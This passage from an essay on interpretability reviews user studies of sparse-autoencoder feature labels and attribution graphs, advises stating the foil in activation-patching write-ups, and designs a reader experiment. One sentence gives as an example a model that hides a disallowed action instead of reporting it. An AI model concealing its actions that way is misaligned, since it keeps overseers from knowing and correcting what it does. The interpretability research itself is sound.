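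Researchers have also tested short labels for the features that sparse autoencoders extract. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people used a label to predict which of two similar texts would activate a feature. On average, they were right about 43.67 of 50 features with labels from the new method and 31.67 with labels from an older one, while guessing would get 25. This tests prediction directly, but three people are very few. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators made 450 predictions each, but only to check whether GPT-5-mini could do the job instead. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people began a study of two image features. They named what each feature responded to and predicted its activations, which took 25 minutes on average.

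Other studies asked people to explore features freely. *ConceptViz* (2025) tested how useful and usable a tool was for 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent 30 minutes of a two-hour video call investigating a model that classifies news articles. Studies like these can show how people use a tool, but not how much the contrast in a finding helps them.

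More elaborate findings are often tested on another language model instead of a human reader. An attribution graph is a diagram of how internal features affected each other and the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *ADAG* that all earlier work of this kind relied on researchers' informal interpretations of the features. Their system describes groups of features, and a language model scores the descriptions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, found that a language model grouped features about as interpretably as people did, but they compared the groups using automatic scores.

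In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into text and train a second model to reconstruct the activations from it. They evaluated the translations with automatic tests, case studies and AI agents that audited models. These methods can show that a translation contains useful information, but people may still not benefit from reading it. Language models could use the information in Hong and Roth's explanations, yet people gained very little from them.

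None of these studies gave people the same internal finding with different foils, or with and without a foil. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) has one of the closest designs. It compares explanations of image features that show only strongly activating images with explanations that also show weakly activating images, or versions of an image with the feature turned up and down. However, GPT-5.6-Terra, rather than people, read the explanations and chose between the test images. Researchers could give people the same materials, but the contrast would be between levels of activation, not between a fact and a foil.

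### Would experts read these findings differently?

Many participants in the user studies were crowd workers or students, while most readers of a paper about a network's internals know what a logit is. These readers may have a specific foil in mind, notice when an altered prompt changes too much, and get more from a contrast than a lay person would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, warns that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but unclear to experts in the subject the model is used for, and vice versa.

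Some of lay people's difficulties come from the format. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues taught 13 philosophy students to read a model's intermediate predictions from heatmaps. Ten of the students had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, so a poor result would have been weak evidence about the finding.

But the existing evidence about experts is not very encouraging. Experts did no better than lay people in Borowski and colleagues' study of image units, and a foil barely helped the machine-learning graduate students in Yin and Neubig's study. Lincroft and colleagues also cite research in which machine-learning practitioners trusted the output of interpretability tools too much and drew conclusions from it that the methods don't support.

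These studies are small, and none of them tested experts on a circuit they cared about. So the objection is a good reason not to assume that null results from crowd workers apply to specialists, but it isn't evidence that specialists benefit. The objection also matters less when the audience is a regulator, a journalist or the public, as it sometimes will be in the investigations Lindsey describes.

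### Writing up a patching result

The advice below is inference, because most of the evidence comes from other kinds of explanation.

Researchers should state the foil and the altered prompt next to the number. The number's meaning depends on both, so this would be right even if contrast didn't help readers. For the example above, they could write, "Copying this activation from the run where John gives the milk into the run where Mary gives it restores 75% of the model's preference for 'Mary' over 'John'." The wording is clumsy, but it avoids the false claim that "this component is 75% responsible for the answer."

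When researchers have a choice, they should use a foil that readers would expect. If a model hid a disallowed action, most people probably want to know why it hid the action rather than reporting it, not why it chose one phrase over another. To find the expected foil, researchers could show a few readers the output and ask what they would have expected instead. The experiment on exercise advice suggests that a well-chosen foil may help people learn more than a random one, but the difference was uncertain, so this is worth only a short pilot. If the expected foil is poor for measurement, researchers can report results for both that foil and one that is easier to measure.

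They should also show several cases or a range. A single prompt pair doesn't show how far the finding extends, and the studies of image units show how easily people learn only about the most extreme examples. A researcher might report that recovery was between 0.4 and 0.9 on 50 pairs of prompts, and include one pair where the patch failed. But more detail doesn't always help. One of the philosophy students generated too many graphs to look at them all. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates how much an explanation could improve a decision if people used it perfectly. For an audit of a model's behaviour, this potential improvement increased with the first three sparse-autoencoder features and then levelled off.

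Studies need to compare explanations with plain examples, because a list of prompts and outputs might teach readers as much about what the model will do as a circuit diagram does, and would take much less work to produce. The same paper recommends testing people without explanations first, to find out what they are missing. If they can already predict the model's behaviour, a finding about its internals can't help them much with that task, though it may still help them monitor or repair the model.

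### Can readers predict an unseen intervention?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without an explanation, and to propose fixes for its errors. For a patching result, a more direct test is to ask readers to predict the effect of a patch they have not seen. Knowing English is often enough to predict that a model will answer "Mary", but not to predict what happens when researchers copy an activation from one run into another.

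In such a test, everybody could study the same ten pairs of prompts, with the model's output before and after the patch. The groups would differ only in the text that came with them:

- no text, so that people have only plain examples
- a description of what the component does, with no foil
- the same description with a foil that similar readers had named beforehand
- the same description with a randomly chosen foil

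Readers would then predict the results of 20 new patches without explanations. Half of the patches should change the model's answer, so that people can't do well by always expecting an effect. Some cases should also test the limits of the finding. For instance, a reader who has understood that a component chooses between names should predict that copying it won't make the model say "the". Readers would also rate their confidence, to show whether an explanation mainly makes people feel that they understand.

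If the description without a foil worked as well as the two descriptions that included one, researchers could leave the foil out of the headline but would still have to report it.

If readers' scores have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, the test would need about 120 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups, but only about 30 per group for a ten-point difference. Recruiting 480 interpretability researchers is unrealistic, but a smaller number could each read several findings, each presented with a different kind of text. Members of the public could take the larger version of the test.
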